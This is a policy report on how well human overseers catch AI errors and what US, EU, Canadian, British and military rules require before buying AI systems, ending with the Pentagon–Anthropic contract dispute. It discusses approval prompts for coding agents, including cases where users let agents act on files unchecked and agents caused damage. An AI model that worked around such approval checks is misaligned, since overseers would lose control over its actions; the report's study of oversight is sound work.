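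Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, ran a test in which 1,053 paid testers worked on a coding project (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). Partway through the session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. An automated classifier blocked 89 percent of the same commands.

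Anthropic used these results to justify replacing most human approvals with its classifier, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers were working in a test environment, where destroying a file would not have harmed them. The comparison also covers only dangerous commands, so it doesn't show how often each side blocked safe ones. Even so, 13.6 percent is so low that a buyer should not rely on routine approvals as its main protection. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

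Claude Code's users approve 97 percent of permission requests but reject 39 percent of the plans that Claude presents before starting work. The approval rate alone proves little, since most commands are harmless, and some of the rejections probably reflect taste, not safety. Still, the rejections suggest that people pay more attention when a request concerns a decision they understand.

Most approval requests give the people reviewing them little information. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that the typical approval prompt in products on the market shows a raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and users' files, and found that user review had contributed to 105. In 80 reports, the user had allowed the agent to act without asking, often to avoid constant requests.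 In 31, the prompt did not show what the command would do. For example, approving a setup script means approving whatever the script contains. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review when short of time.

### Which remedies work

Training in AI is the most obvious remedy but one of the least reliable. The physicians in Pakistan had been trained and still followed wrong advice. Practice with feedback looks more promising, since Dissanayake's participants nearly doubled their success after seeing their first results. But every participant got that feedback, so the researchers could not separate its effect from the effect of practice alone. In an experiment described in The Parliament Magazine, people worked with an algorithm over several rounds and did not learn to disregard its poor recommendations.

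The people in that experiment had also received an explanation of how the algorithm worked. Explanations can even increase trust in wrong recommendations, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education. *Trusting the Tool* offers a way to reconcile the conflicting results by proposing that explanations reduce over-reliance when they make checking the answer easier than solving the problem alone. If so, a link to the payslip behind a fraud warning should help a clerk more than a paragraph on why the claimant seems suspicious.

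There is better support for making people decide before they see the AI's answer. *Trusting the Tool* cites evidence that this reduces over-reliance. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) found that keeping the person's and the AI's judgements separate, then combining them, produced more accurate results than giving people the AI's answer as advice. However, the order may matter less in some work. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a 2026 trial in which doctors used AI for either a first or a second opinion. Both groups made better diagnoses than doctors with conventional resources, but neither clearly beat the AI working alone. An independent judgement on every case also uses much of the time that the AI was meant to save, so it may be practical only for the most serious decisions or for a sample.

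Research has not clearly shown that overseers with fewer cases catch more errors. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists, describes the evidence on time pressure as inconclusive and suggests that the effect depends on the task. The extra minutes that Dissanayake's successful participants spent may have helped them find the defect, or finding it may have given them more to do. Staff still need a lower caseload where they cannot read the files in the time they have, but they may not use the extra time to check.

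The choice of system also affects how many cases people must review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. Reaching 76 percent reliability required people to review 39.2 percent of one system's cases and 29.6 percent of the other's.

Another approach is to show people the AI's answer only when the system is fairly certain. According to *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), this reduces the harm from automation bias overall but increases false negatives, where people miss something that is there. Flagging uncertain cases for extra human attention can also disadvantage some groups. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) gives the example of lenders who override a model's uncertain recommendations to grant loans. If they do this more often to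 members of one group, that group does worse than it would have with the model alone.

Seeded errors are known mistakes that a tester places among ordinary cases. They are a well-established way to measure overseers, and most of the experiments above used them. It is much less certain whether they also keep people alert. In Dissanayake's study, participants who had just met an obvious failure fixed 12 of 24 silent defects in the next task. They fixed only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The numbers are small, but if the effect is real, one mistake makes people careful only briefly. An agency would then have to seed errors often, which none of these studies tested over months of normal work.

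### Green's case against relying on oversight

Ben Green, who studies algorithms in government at the University of Michigan, surveyed 41 policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) and argues that the policies themselves are flawed. He found that people cannot do what the policies ask of them. If the oversight does not work, requiring it makes a faulty or controversial algorithm look acceptable without fixing it. The agency can then say that a person makes the final decision, and the vendor can say that its product only advises, so the person using the algorithm takes the blame.

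Green would therefore reverse the burden of proof. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one for that decision and show evidence that the proposed form of oversight works. The public could then review the justification, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval.

Human review does sometimes work. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) studied recruiters who received AI recommendations of candidates. On a scale where higher scores meant more equal treatment of men and women, the recommendations alone scored at most 0.699, and the recruiters' selections from them scored 0.791. *For the record*, a review of software that writes up medical consultations, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6 percent to 7.8 percent. The Parliament Magazine reports that child welfare experts in Britain have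 corrected wrong algorithmic advice.

These successes have little in common with a clerk approving a risk score. Someone checking a transcript can compare it with what the speaker said, and a child welfare expert may have information about a family that the algorithm lacks. Even with notes, reviewers find omissions harder to spot than errors. The examples show that Green's first claim is too broad if it means people can never oversee algorithms well. They do not weaken the demand for evidence, because an agency cannot tell in advance whether its case will resemble that of the recruiters or that of Anthropic's testers.

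In a policy brief on the EU's AI Act for the German research institute ZEW, Walter (2023) proposes testing human oversight and not relying on it where the tests show that it fails to prevent harm or increases it. Both sides could accept this position. It is narrower than Green's proposal, since a test cannot settle whether the public wants an algorithm to make a certain kind of decision.

Another reply to Green is that people make mistakes without AI too. The professionals who decided alone in the Joint Research Centre's experiment also discriminated. In a trial described in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists made 5,264 diagnoses with AI assistance. In 477 of them, the pathologist was wrong without the AI and right with it. Accuracy got worse in fewer cases. An agency that rejected this tool because its overseers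 missed some of the AI's errors would have kept a less accurate service. The evidence Green asks for should therefore include how well staff do the job now, as well as how the AI performs with and without them.

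## What civilian rules require before an AI system is bought

Ben Green argues that an agency should show that its form of oversight works before adopting an algorithm. None of the main civilian rules clearly requires such evidence before the agency signs a contract. Most require human oversight, but the duty usually takes effect when the system goes into use. By then the agency has chosen a supplier, and a better review screen may cost extra.

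### The two US memoranda

On 3 April 2025 OMB issued two memoranda that cover most civilian federal AI. Vought's memorandum, M-25-22, covers buying AI. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), or M-25-21, governs how agencies use AI, whether they bought it or built it. Neither applies to AI in national security systems, which have separate rules.

Both memoranda replaced versions from the Biden administration. In *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda*, Friedler and Selbst (2026) trace the Biden and Trump versions to the same decade of advocacy by civil society, industry and academics. Both administrations required agencies to have minimum risk management practices in place before using AI. Because the requirement has survived one change of administration, suppliers have some reason to design for it.

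The strictest duties in M-25-21 apply to "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on matters such as civil rights, safety or access to services. Some uses are presumed to be high-impact, including deciding who is eligible for benefits and detecting fraudulent claims. An agency cannot avoid the label just by having a clerk confirm each result, because AI can be high-impact with or without human oversight.

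For high-impact AI, an agency must follow seven minimum practices. Four of them affect oversight directly:

- It must test the system before deployment in a way that reflects expected real-world outcomes. If it cannot see the code or the model, it can query the service and study the outputs, or give the vendor test data and obtain the results.
- It must complete an impact assessment before deployment. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system reviews the assessment, and an official signs to accept the risk.
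- It must train and assess the people who operate the system. The training must be specific to that system, and the agency must repeat it periodically.
- It must ensure human oversight, intervention and accountability "suitable for high-impact use cases", with a fail-safe where practicable.

The other three practices are monitoring the system in use, offering people a timely human review or appeal, and collecting feedback from users and the public.

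The memorandum's wording on oversight leaves nearly everything to the agency. It sets no limit on caseload and no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch. The duty to assess operators is more useful, because an agency could meet it by testing clerks on cases with planted errors, though a short quiz on the software's menus would probably also suffice. The memorandum creates no rights for the public, so a claimant can't rely on it to challenge an agency's poor choice in court.

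These practices apply before and during use, but M-25-22 makes some of them part of the purchase. When practicable, the agency must disclose in the solicitation whether the planned use is high-impact or reasonably likely to become so during the contract. For such systems, the agency must also tell vendors what documentation it will need from them, for example to complete the impact assessment.

During source selection, the agency must test the proposed systems "to the greatest extent practicable". It should also check the bids for new risks and for anything that would make it hard to comply with M-25-21. The contract must ensure compliance with the minimum practices and let the agency evaluate the system regularly. For its own evaluations, the agency must use data it has defined, and the vendor should not have access to those data. Withholding the data matters for seeded errors, since a vendor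 that has seen the test cases can prepare for them.

However, the test of bids only has to cover the product. An agency could run 1,000 old claims through each bidder's model, compare the error rates and satisfy Vought's requirement without having any clerks use the models. It would then find out how well people supervise the winning system only when it prepared to deploy it. An agency is free to test human supervision earlier, and the instruction to look for compliance problems in the bids gives it a good reason to.

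FAS, the Federation of American Scientists, found that agencies and vendors have difficulty working out when in a purchase the risk and impact assessments should take place. Memoranda M-25-21 and M-25-22 also describe high-impact AI differently. Under M-25-21, the AI's output must be "a principal basis" for the decision, while a footnote in M-25-22 has "the primary basis". A decision can have several principal bases but only one primary one, so an official who wanted to avoid the extra duties could rely on the footnote. The broader wording ought to prevail, because the footnote adopts the meaning given in M-25-21.

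### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act divides the duty of oversight between the provider, usually the company that develops the system and sells it under its own name, and the deployer, the organisation that uses it. A public body that has a system built and puts it into service under its own name can also be the provider, in which case it has both sets of duties.

Article 14 covers design. Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the provider must build a high-risk system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. The people assigned to do this must be able to:

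- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults;
- remain aware that they may rely on it too much;
- interpret its output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse that output;
- stop the system safely.

The provider can build the necessary oversight measures into the system or identify measures for the deployer to carry out. A buyer should find out early how a supplier has divided them, because a supplier that relies heavily on measures the deployer must carry out may offer a lower price and leave the agency to pay for extra reviewers.

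The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary "competence, training and authority", as well as support. Together the two articles address three of the four conditions for meaningful oversight: information, skill and authority. Neither mentions the fourth, time. An overseer given four minutes to review a file that needs fifteen might argue that the agency has not provided the necessary support, but Article 26 also leaves deployers free to organise their own resources.

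The Act is unusual in naming automation bias, but it requires only that overseers be able to stay aware of it. Awareness may not help much, since the warning in the Joint Research Centre's experiment made no measurable difference. Laux and Ruschemeier argue in *Automation bias in the AI Act* (2025) that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. The context includes quotas and performance ratings, which the deployer controls.

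A more exact requirement applies to systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as faces in a crowd. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. But EU or national law can lift this requirement for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where public bodies perhaps have the most use for such systems.

For most high-risk uses listed in the Act, including benefits decisions, the supplier assesses its own compliance. Only biometric systems may need an assessment by an outside body. The buyer of a benefits system will therefore receive the supplier's own declaration that people can oversee the system effectively, and should ask what tests support that claim.

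Neither article prevents a public body from signing a contract for a system that does not comply. The nearest thing to a prohibition is a rule that a public authority may not use a high-risk system it finds is missing from the EU's database, and must inform the provider or distributor. A careless buyer could discover this after awarding the contract. Article 27 also requires public bodies to assess the system's effect on fundamental rights before first use, and to describe in that assessment how they will carry out human oversight.

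### When the European duties begin

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. A week before that date, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include benefits, hiring and policing, and from 2 August 2028 to AI that serves as a safety component in regulated products. Legislators attributed the delay to the late arrival of technical standards and national supervisory bodies. They did not change the wording of Articles 14 and 26.

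Systems already on the market have longer to comply. The rules apply to them only if their design changes significantly, but providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The European Union has clarified that this grace period covers a type and model of system, not just individual copies.

Suppose a supplier first sells a fraud-detection system in early 2027, and a benefits agency buys a copy in March 2028 on a five-year contract. If the design stays the same, the system need not comply with Article 14 until August 2030, more than two years into the contract. The agency will then depend on the supplier to make it comply, and if the contract doesn't say who pays for the work, the agency may have to. An agency buying in 2026 or 2027 is in a similar position, so it would be sensible to write the substance of Article 14 into the requirements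 now.

The Omnibus also weakened Article 4, which already applied. Providers and deployers used to have to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI. Now they must take measures to help staff learn about it, but need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. Until December 2027, this is the Act's main requirement on the skills of people who supervise AI.

### The European standard on human oversight

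A technical standard could make Article 14 more precise. If a supplier follows a harmonised standard that the EU has published in its Official Journal, the law presumes that the system meets the corresponding requirements. The European standards bodies missed deadlines of April and then August 2025 for the standards on high-risk systems. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), they had published only one by the paper's last update in October 2026. That standard covers quality management in companies that provide AI, and the others were still in development.

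The standard on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, is a draft. DIN, Germany's standards body, published an English version, *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), on 7 August, and the public could comment until 7 October. The draft sorts oversight measures into retrospective review, intervention triggered by an alert and continuous monitoring. It has separate clauses on how quickly a person must react, overload, cases where real-time intervention is technically impossible, and measures that the supplier leaves to the deployer.

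DIN's draft also has a clause on testing for automation bias, which goes further than the Act's reference to awareness. Comments may still change the draft, and suppliers will be free to show compliance in other ways. But a buyer can already use the draft's headings as a checklist for its own requirements, and ask bidders how they would test for automation bias.

### Canada and Britain

Canada's federal rule is older than the American and European ones and covers more of the ways staff use AI. It applies to systems that make administrative decisions or help an officer make them. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* confirms that this includes cases where the officer makes the final decision. The rule applies whether or not the system's output was a principal basis for that decision.

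A department answers a questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, which places the system at one of four levels. Level I means little or no effect on people, and any effect is brief and reversible. At Level IV the effects are very serious and irreversible. The duties in the 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* increase with the level:

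| | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human involvement | System may decide alone | System may decide alone | People intervene at set points and make the final decision | Same as Level III |
| Staff training | No specific duty | Documentation | Documentation and courses | Recurring courses, with proof of completion |
| Approval to operate | No special approval | No special approval | Head of the department | Treasury Board |

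At Level II and above, outside or government experts must review the system, and the department must publish the review, or a plain summary of it, before the system goes live. The public can therefore read the experts' criticism before the system decides any real cases, though probably after the department has chosen a supplier.

The directive requires a department that uses proprietary software to keep the right to access and test it. The easiest time to write that right into the contract is before award.

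The approval rule at the higher levels is stronger than anything in the American memoranda, where an official inside the agency accepts the risk. A Level IV system cannot operate without the consent of a body outside the department that wants it. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat also requires that a system allow for human intervention and that a person make the final decision at Levels III and IV. But it does not require anyone to show that this person catches the system's mistakes, which is the weakness Green identified.

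Britain relies more on guidance and publication. The government's *AI Playbook for the UK Government* (2025) is advisory, and one of its ten principles is meaningful human control at the right stages. The Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, which is mandatory for central departments, requires a public record of each tool that significantly influences decisions affecting the public or deals with the public directly. The record describes how people review the tool's output and what training they receive. Departments publish it once the tool is in a pilot or in use, so it doesn't help the buyer choose.

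British data protection law adds a duty that applies to each decision. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, anyone affected by a significant, solely automated decision can ask for human intervention and contest the result. A decision is solely automated if no person was meaningfully involved in it. A clerk who approves every recommendation without reading it may not count as meaningfully involved, so agencies have a legal reason to check what their overseers actually do.

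### Which duties apply before award

| Rule | Who owes the duty | What it requires for oversight | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| US M-25-22 | Federal agency | Early judgement on high-impact use; disclosure to vendors; tests of bids; contract terms that ensure the minimum practices | Before solicitation and before award |
| US M-25-21 | Federal agency | Testing, impact assessment, operator training and assessment, suitable human oversight | Before use and during use |
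| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Provider | A design that lets people understand, override and stop the system | Before sale or first use, from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| EU AI Act, Article 26 | Deployer | Overseers with competence, training, authority and support | During use, from the same dates |
| Canada's directive | Federal department | Impact assessment and expert review; a human final decision at Levels III and IV | Before production and during use |
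| Britain's transparency standard | Central department | A public description of the human role | During a pilot or use |
| Britain's data protection law | Organisation making the decision | Human intervention on request after a significant automated decision | After each decision |

M-25-22 is the only rule in the table written for the purchase, and two of its most useful duties, disclosure and the test of bids, apply only where practicable. Under the other schemes, if the law will require trained overseers or a stop function on the first day of use, the buyer needs to put them in the solicitation. Model contract clauses can help with the wording.

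### Evidence of compliance

Articles 14 and 26 do not apply until December 2027, so there is no record of compliance yet. In the United States, agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document the minimum practices for high-impact AI. They must safely discontinue any use that does not comply.

An agency's chief AI officer can waive a practice for a particular system only if the officer finds in writing that following it would increase risks overall or create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. OMB requires the officer to report each waiver within 30 days and certify every year that it is still valid. The agency must publish a summary of its waivers, or state that it has none.

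Published waivers are relatively easy to check, but a short list can mislead. An agency with no waivers may have followed every practice, or it may have decided that few of its systems were high-impact. If an official decides that a use presumed to be high-impact is not, the official must document the reasons and the agency must publish a summary. For other uses, an agency can decide that a system is not high-impact without publishing anything about the decision.

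Published inventories of AI have been unreliable. This matters for oversight because an agency that does not know which of its systems use AI cannot know which ones need an overseer. In December 2023, GAO reported that 20 of the 23 agencies it examined had submitted an inventory, but 15 of those inventories had incomplete or inaccurate entries. In a separate 2024 review, GAO found that one of the Department of Homeland Security's two listed uses of AI for cybersecurity was not AI. Agencies may have improved since then.

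GAO's 2026 review of AI purchases deals more directly with what happens before a contract is awarded. The problems it found at Veterans Affairs and FEMA suggest that agencies will struggle most with writing criteria for judging bids and keeping the records that monitoring requires. However, the review did not audit compliance with M-25-22, and many of the purchases probably began before the memorandum took effect.

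Outside the United States, the number of published records looks low. The UK Parliament's Public Accounts Committee reported in March 2025 that the transparency standard had produced only 33 records by that January. In Canada, a register compiled by Joanna Redden and colleagues at Western University listed about 300 government uses of AI and automation in 2024, but departments had published about 20 impact assessments. Many of the 300 tools may not have needed one, since some did not support decisions about people and others predated the directive. The gap does not prove that departments broke the rules, but someone should check the tools that neither reason covers.

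### How purchases escape review

M-25-22 exempts common commercial products with AI embedded in them. To decide whether a product qualifies, agencies are told to consider whether it is widely available to the public and whether it has substantial uses apart from AI. A word processor that corrects grammar would probably be exempt, but one that an agency buys mainly for its AI would probably not.

The exemption is reasonable for spelling suggestions, but a product can change after the agency has bought it. If the supplier of an ordinary office package adds a feature that ranks job applicants, the agency may have bought high-impact AI without taking any of the steps in M-25-22. The duties in M-25-21 would probably still apply, since they cover the AI function, not the whole product. The agency would then have to arrange oversight for a feature whose design it had no chance to influence. Vought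 recommends only that agencies consider requiring notice of new AI features.

Pilots are exempt from the minimum practices if they are limited in scale and duration and the chief AI officer certifies them. Where possible, people affected must be able to opt out. Pilots are one of the best ways to learn whether overseers can do their job, so a light procedure makes sense. But OMB sets no maximum length or number of cases. A pilot can also create pressure to buy, because by the end staff have learned the system and the agency has connected its data to it.

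The EU also lets providers exempt some systems on its high-risk list from the oversight duties. The provider must conclude that the system poses no significant risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task, and document its reasoning. Systems that profile people cannot be exempted. A buyer that disagrees with the provider's conclusion can still require the same oversight in its solicitation.

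Other purchases never reach the officials who would apply the rules. The best evidence comes from American cities, which the federal memoranda do not bind. For *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI*, Johnson, Silva and colleagues (2025) held semi-structured interviews with 19 employees who oversee AI procurement in seven cities. They found that procurement practices based on decades-old laws and habits largely determine which AI a city buys and who has power over it.

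Those practices assume that a significant purchase begins with a solicitation. Johnson and colleagues describe several ways in which AI reaches city staff without one:

- **Small purchases.** Cities let staff buy cheap items without competition. Price is a poor guide to the harm AI can do. If 20 caseworkers each use a tool that costs $30 a month, the city pays $7,200 a year, which may fall below its threshold even if the tool influences thousands of cases.
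- **Free trials.** A department that pays nothing may have no purchase for anyone to review.
- **New features in existing products.** The city has already signed the contract, so an update can introduce AI without a new decision to buy.

The study shows that these routes exist, but its 19 interviews cannot show how much AI arrives through them. The interviewees already worked on AI procurement, so cities with nobody in that role may well miss more of it.

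Federal agencies have similar gaps, as the General Services Administration's unrequested chatbot and FEMA's planning tool showed. M-25-22 has no minimum price, but it applies to contracts that follow a solicitation and to options to renew or extend. It therefore arguably does not cover free trials or small purchases on a government payment card, and it may not cover a new feature until the contract comes up for renewal.

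A review triggered by use rather than price would catch more of these cases. Federal agencies already have such a review for security. An official must authorise any AI system that runs as an information system for the agency before anyone deploys it, however the agency obtained it. Agencies could use the authorisation form to record who will oversee the system, how many cases each person will handle and what test they have passed. This check could still miss a feature added to a product the agency has already authorised, so the agency would also need to require suppliers to leave new AI features switched off until it has reviewed them.

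## Human judgment requirements in military AI contracts

The Pentagon has a separate rule from the OMB memoranda for weapons that can choose their own targets: three senior officials must approve a design before full development begins. None of the main civilian rules gives anyone a comparable veto so early in a purchase. But the Pentagon's rule does not cover software that only advises people, and it was not written for general-purpose AI models that staff use for many tasks. In 2026 the Pentagon and one of its suppliers, Anthropic, fought over who should set limits on the use of such models.

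### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. It still counts as autonomous if an operator can override it. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only what an operator has selected, either a single target or a specific group, such as a particular flight of enemy aircraft. A whole type of aircraft or tank is too broad to count as a specific group.

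US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires developers to design autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems so that commanders and operators can "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not define "appropriate". Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the Department for keeping this wording from the 2012 version without making it clearer.

The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) explains that the required human judgment can lie in deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, which may then operate without a person approving each shot. A commander who studies an area, concludes that only enemy vehicles are in it and releases a weapon there for 30 minutes might satisfy the requirement without seeing any of the targets the weapon picks.

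The directive is more specific about the equipment. The interface must be easy for trained operators to understand, give clear feedback on what the system is doing and provide clear procedures for switching functions on and off. If the weapon cannot complete an attack within the time and area the commander intended, it must stop or request the operator's input. The armed services must also certify that operators have had suitable training. These rules cover operators' information, skill and some of their authority, but they set no minimum for how often operators must notice the system's errors.

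### Whether the first review controls the award

Unless a weapon is exempt, it needs approval twice:

| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Who must approve | Under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering; vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and sustainment; vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff |
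| Human judgment | The design has the features that people need to exercise it | A demonstration has shown that the system, interface and training allow it |
| Testing | Plans exist | Tests have assessed the weapon in realistic conditions |
| Legal review | Preliminary | Complete |

The Department may not develop or field the weapon unless all three officials approve. MANPRINT assessors never had such a veto. However, the officials who hold it are senior leaders with many other concerns, not human factors specialists. The working group that supports them includes testers, lawyers and AI staff, but the directive does not give a seat to the office that sets training policy.

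In a major programme, formal development begins at Milestone B. The first review therefore comes before the Department awards development contracts, and officials can send a design back while changing it is still fairly cheap. In other programmes, formal development begins only after the preliminary design review. By then a contractor has probably been working on the design for some time under an earlier contract.

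The directive requires both reviews only for weapons that the Department will develop and then field, or put into operational use. A weapon that the Department buys ready-made may therefore face only the second review, which comes before fielding, so the Department could have paid for the weapon before anyone reviewed it.

The first review also has to rely on designs and plans. Reviewers could catch a weapon that nobody can switch off, but they would probably miss a display that operators misread under pressure. A programme could pass before any operator had tried even a mock-up. The second review requires a demonstration, which is much better evidence, but by then a refusal would mean abandoning or reworking a finished system. The first review therefore gives major programmes a control before award, but it is a weak test of whether people can oversee the weapon.

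It is hard to know how strictly officials apply either review. DefenseScoop (2023) reported that the Department was staying quiet about the reviews. Congress has since required an annual report, through 2029, on the lethal autonomous weapons the Department has approved and deployed.

### Exemptions and the waiver

Four groups of weapons do not need the senior reviews:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode;
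- autonomous weapons that an operator supervises and that defend bases or crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, provided that they target equipment and not people;
- supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles or vessels, again by targeting equipment;
- weapons that act on equipment by non-lethal and non-physical means, for example by disabling its electronics.

The exemption for defending bases exists because nobody can approve each shot when dozens of missiles arrive at once. It would probably cover a system such as Patriot, whose operators accepted the computer's mistake in 2003. Exempt weapons must still meet the directive's rules on design, testing and training, and programme staff are supposed to document why a weapon is exempt. But no senior official outside the programme has to confirm that the weapon's operators can recognise a false alarm.

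In cases of "urgent military need", any of the officials who conduct the reviews may ask the Deputy Secretary of Defense to waive them. The directive does not define urgency or limit how long a waiver lasts. A waiver removes the reviews but not the duty to design for human judgment. *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws, records a provision on notification of waivers.

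### Advice and general-purpose models

The directive covers only weapons, and this limit matters more than its exemptions. Software like Maven, which finds and ranks possible targets for a person to consider, either falls outside the directive or counts as part of a semi-autonomous weapon, which is exempt from senior review.

Suppose such a tool proposes 60 targets an hour to one officer, who must accept or reject each. Because the officer selects every target, the weapon then used counts as semi-autonomous, and no senior official has to review it. Yet the officer has only one minute to check each proposal and may not have access to the original images. Under the directive, human judgment is supposed to enter when someone selects the target, but here the officer may be adding very little.

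*Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the whole chain of software leading to an attack should be treated as a weapon system in its own right. A House bill proposes a less drastic remedy. It would require the Pentagon to set guidelines for AI that recommends or materially influences decisions on the use of force, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*.

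General-purpose models are even harder to fit into the directive because they have no single use to review. An officer could use the same language model to summarise reports and to suggest targets. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Department is not publicly known to be using any leading AI model inside an autonomous weapon. If it later did, the weapon would need review, but the Department might have signed the contract for the model years earlier.

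### Whether the directive has changed

The Department did not amend the directive in 2025. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which ordered an update within 90 days, by 3 September, and annual reviews after that. The Washington Examiner's *Trump’s AI mandate*, an opinion article published that week, still treated the update as unfinished. It is unclear whether the Department has issued one since, so anyone drafting a contract should check the current text before relying on the 2023 wording. The Department must tell the congressional defence committees about any change within 30 days.

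NSPM-11 may also fill part of the gap on advisory software. It ordered a policy for AI in all national security systems that is consistent, as appropriate, with M-25-21, the civilian memorandum that requires human oversight of high-impact AI.

### Britain's wider but softer rule

The British Ministry of Defence's Joint Service Publication 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (November 2024), covers AI in general, including weapons and decision-support tools. It requires each major defence organisation to have a senior officer responsible for the ethical use of AI. Project teams must assess ethical risks from the start, keep that assessment up to date and refer serious risks to more senior people.

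Before inviting bids, a team that follows the policy should therefore know what the system is for, who is responsible for it and what people will do when it is in use. It can then put these points into the requirements. Like the ministry's policy on human factors, JSP 936 applies directly to the ministry's own teams and to suppliers only through the contract. It relies mainly on assessments and assurance evidence, and sets no general minimum for how many errors operators must catch.

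The British policy would cover the officer who receives 60 proposed targets an hour, but the American reviews would not. The American reviews do, however, give named officials a clearer power to stop a project. A buyer would benefit from combining the two by assessing every AI system that influences the use of force and letting someone outside the project block those with the most serious risks.

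### "Any lawful use"

No rule specifically covered general-purpose models, so many of the practical limits on them came from the suppliers' own terms. According to a court order reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026), the Department began using Anthropic's Claude models in connection with military operations in 2024. In July 2025 it announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI.

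On 9 January 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth issued a new AI strategy (Department of War, 2026). Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that vendors would have to let the Department use their models for "any lawful use". Officials have 180 days to add this language to AI contracts, according to *Guidance Department of War AI Strategy*, a summary by the technology reseller Carahsoft. A clause for civilian contracts uses similar licence wording.

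Under such a term, the supplier gives up the right to forbid lawful uses. The term neither requires a particular form of oversight nor prevents the Department from requiring one elsewhere in the contract.

The Congressional Research Service describes the dispute that followed, relying partly on press reports. Claude was reportedly used in the January operation to capture the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic asked the Department how it was using Claude, and the Department's officials became concerned that the company might object to some uses and try to restrict them. The officials asked for permission to use the model for all lawful purposes. Anthropic was reportedly willing to adapt its usage policy but wanted to keep its bans on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

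On 27 February, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then directed the Department to designate the company a supply-chain risk to national security, and barred defence contractors from doing business with it. The Department had up to six months to move to other products.

### The conflicting rulings

The Department made two designations under different laws, and Anthropic challenged them in different courts (Anthropic, 2026). In California, Judge Rita Lin set one aside on 27 August. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes the government's record of its reasons as "slim". According to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the court found that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated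 against Anthropic for its speech.

On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, DC, upheld the other designation 2–1, with Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissenting. Krumins and Ligon (2026), in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, report that Judge Gregory Katsas's opinion found no breach of the law or the Constitution, because it was the Secretary's job to balance the risks of new technology.

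On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) argued on 20 November that the court probably would, since it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. As of the latest reports from November, the case was still open and the appeals ruling was in force, so Anthropic entered December with one designation set aside and the other still in effect.

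The question in both cases was whether the government could use supply-chain law against a supplier that refused its terms, not what limits an AI contract should contain. The administrative law blog Notice & Comment pointed out that the Department could have wound down the relationship through ordinary procurement channels. A buyer that dislikes a supplier's terms can usually decline to sign, let the contract expire or end it for convenience.

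### The government's case

The government's main argument is that elected officials, not companies, should have the authority to decide what the armed forces may do. Voters elect the president and Congress, and officers answer for their actions through a chain of command, while a company answers to its owners and customers. If each of four suppliers could add its own limits, a commander might be allowed to do something with one model and not with another, for reasons that no elected official had approved.

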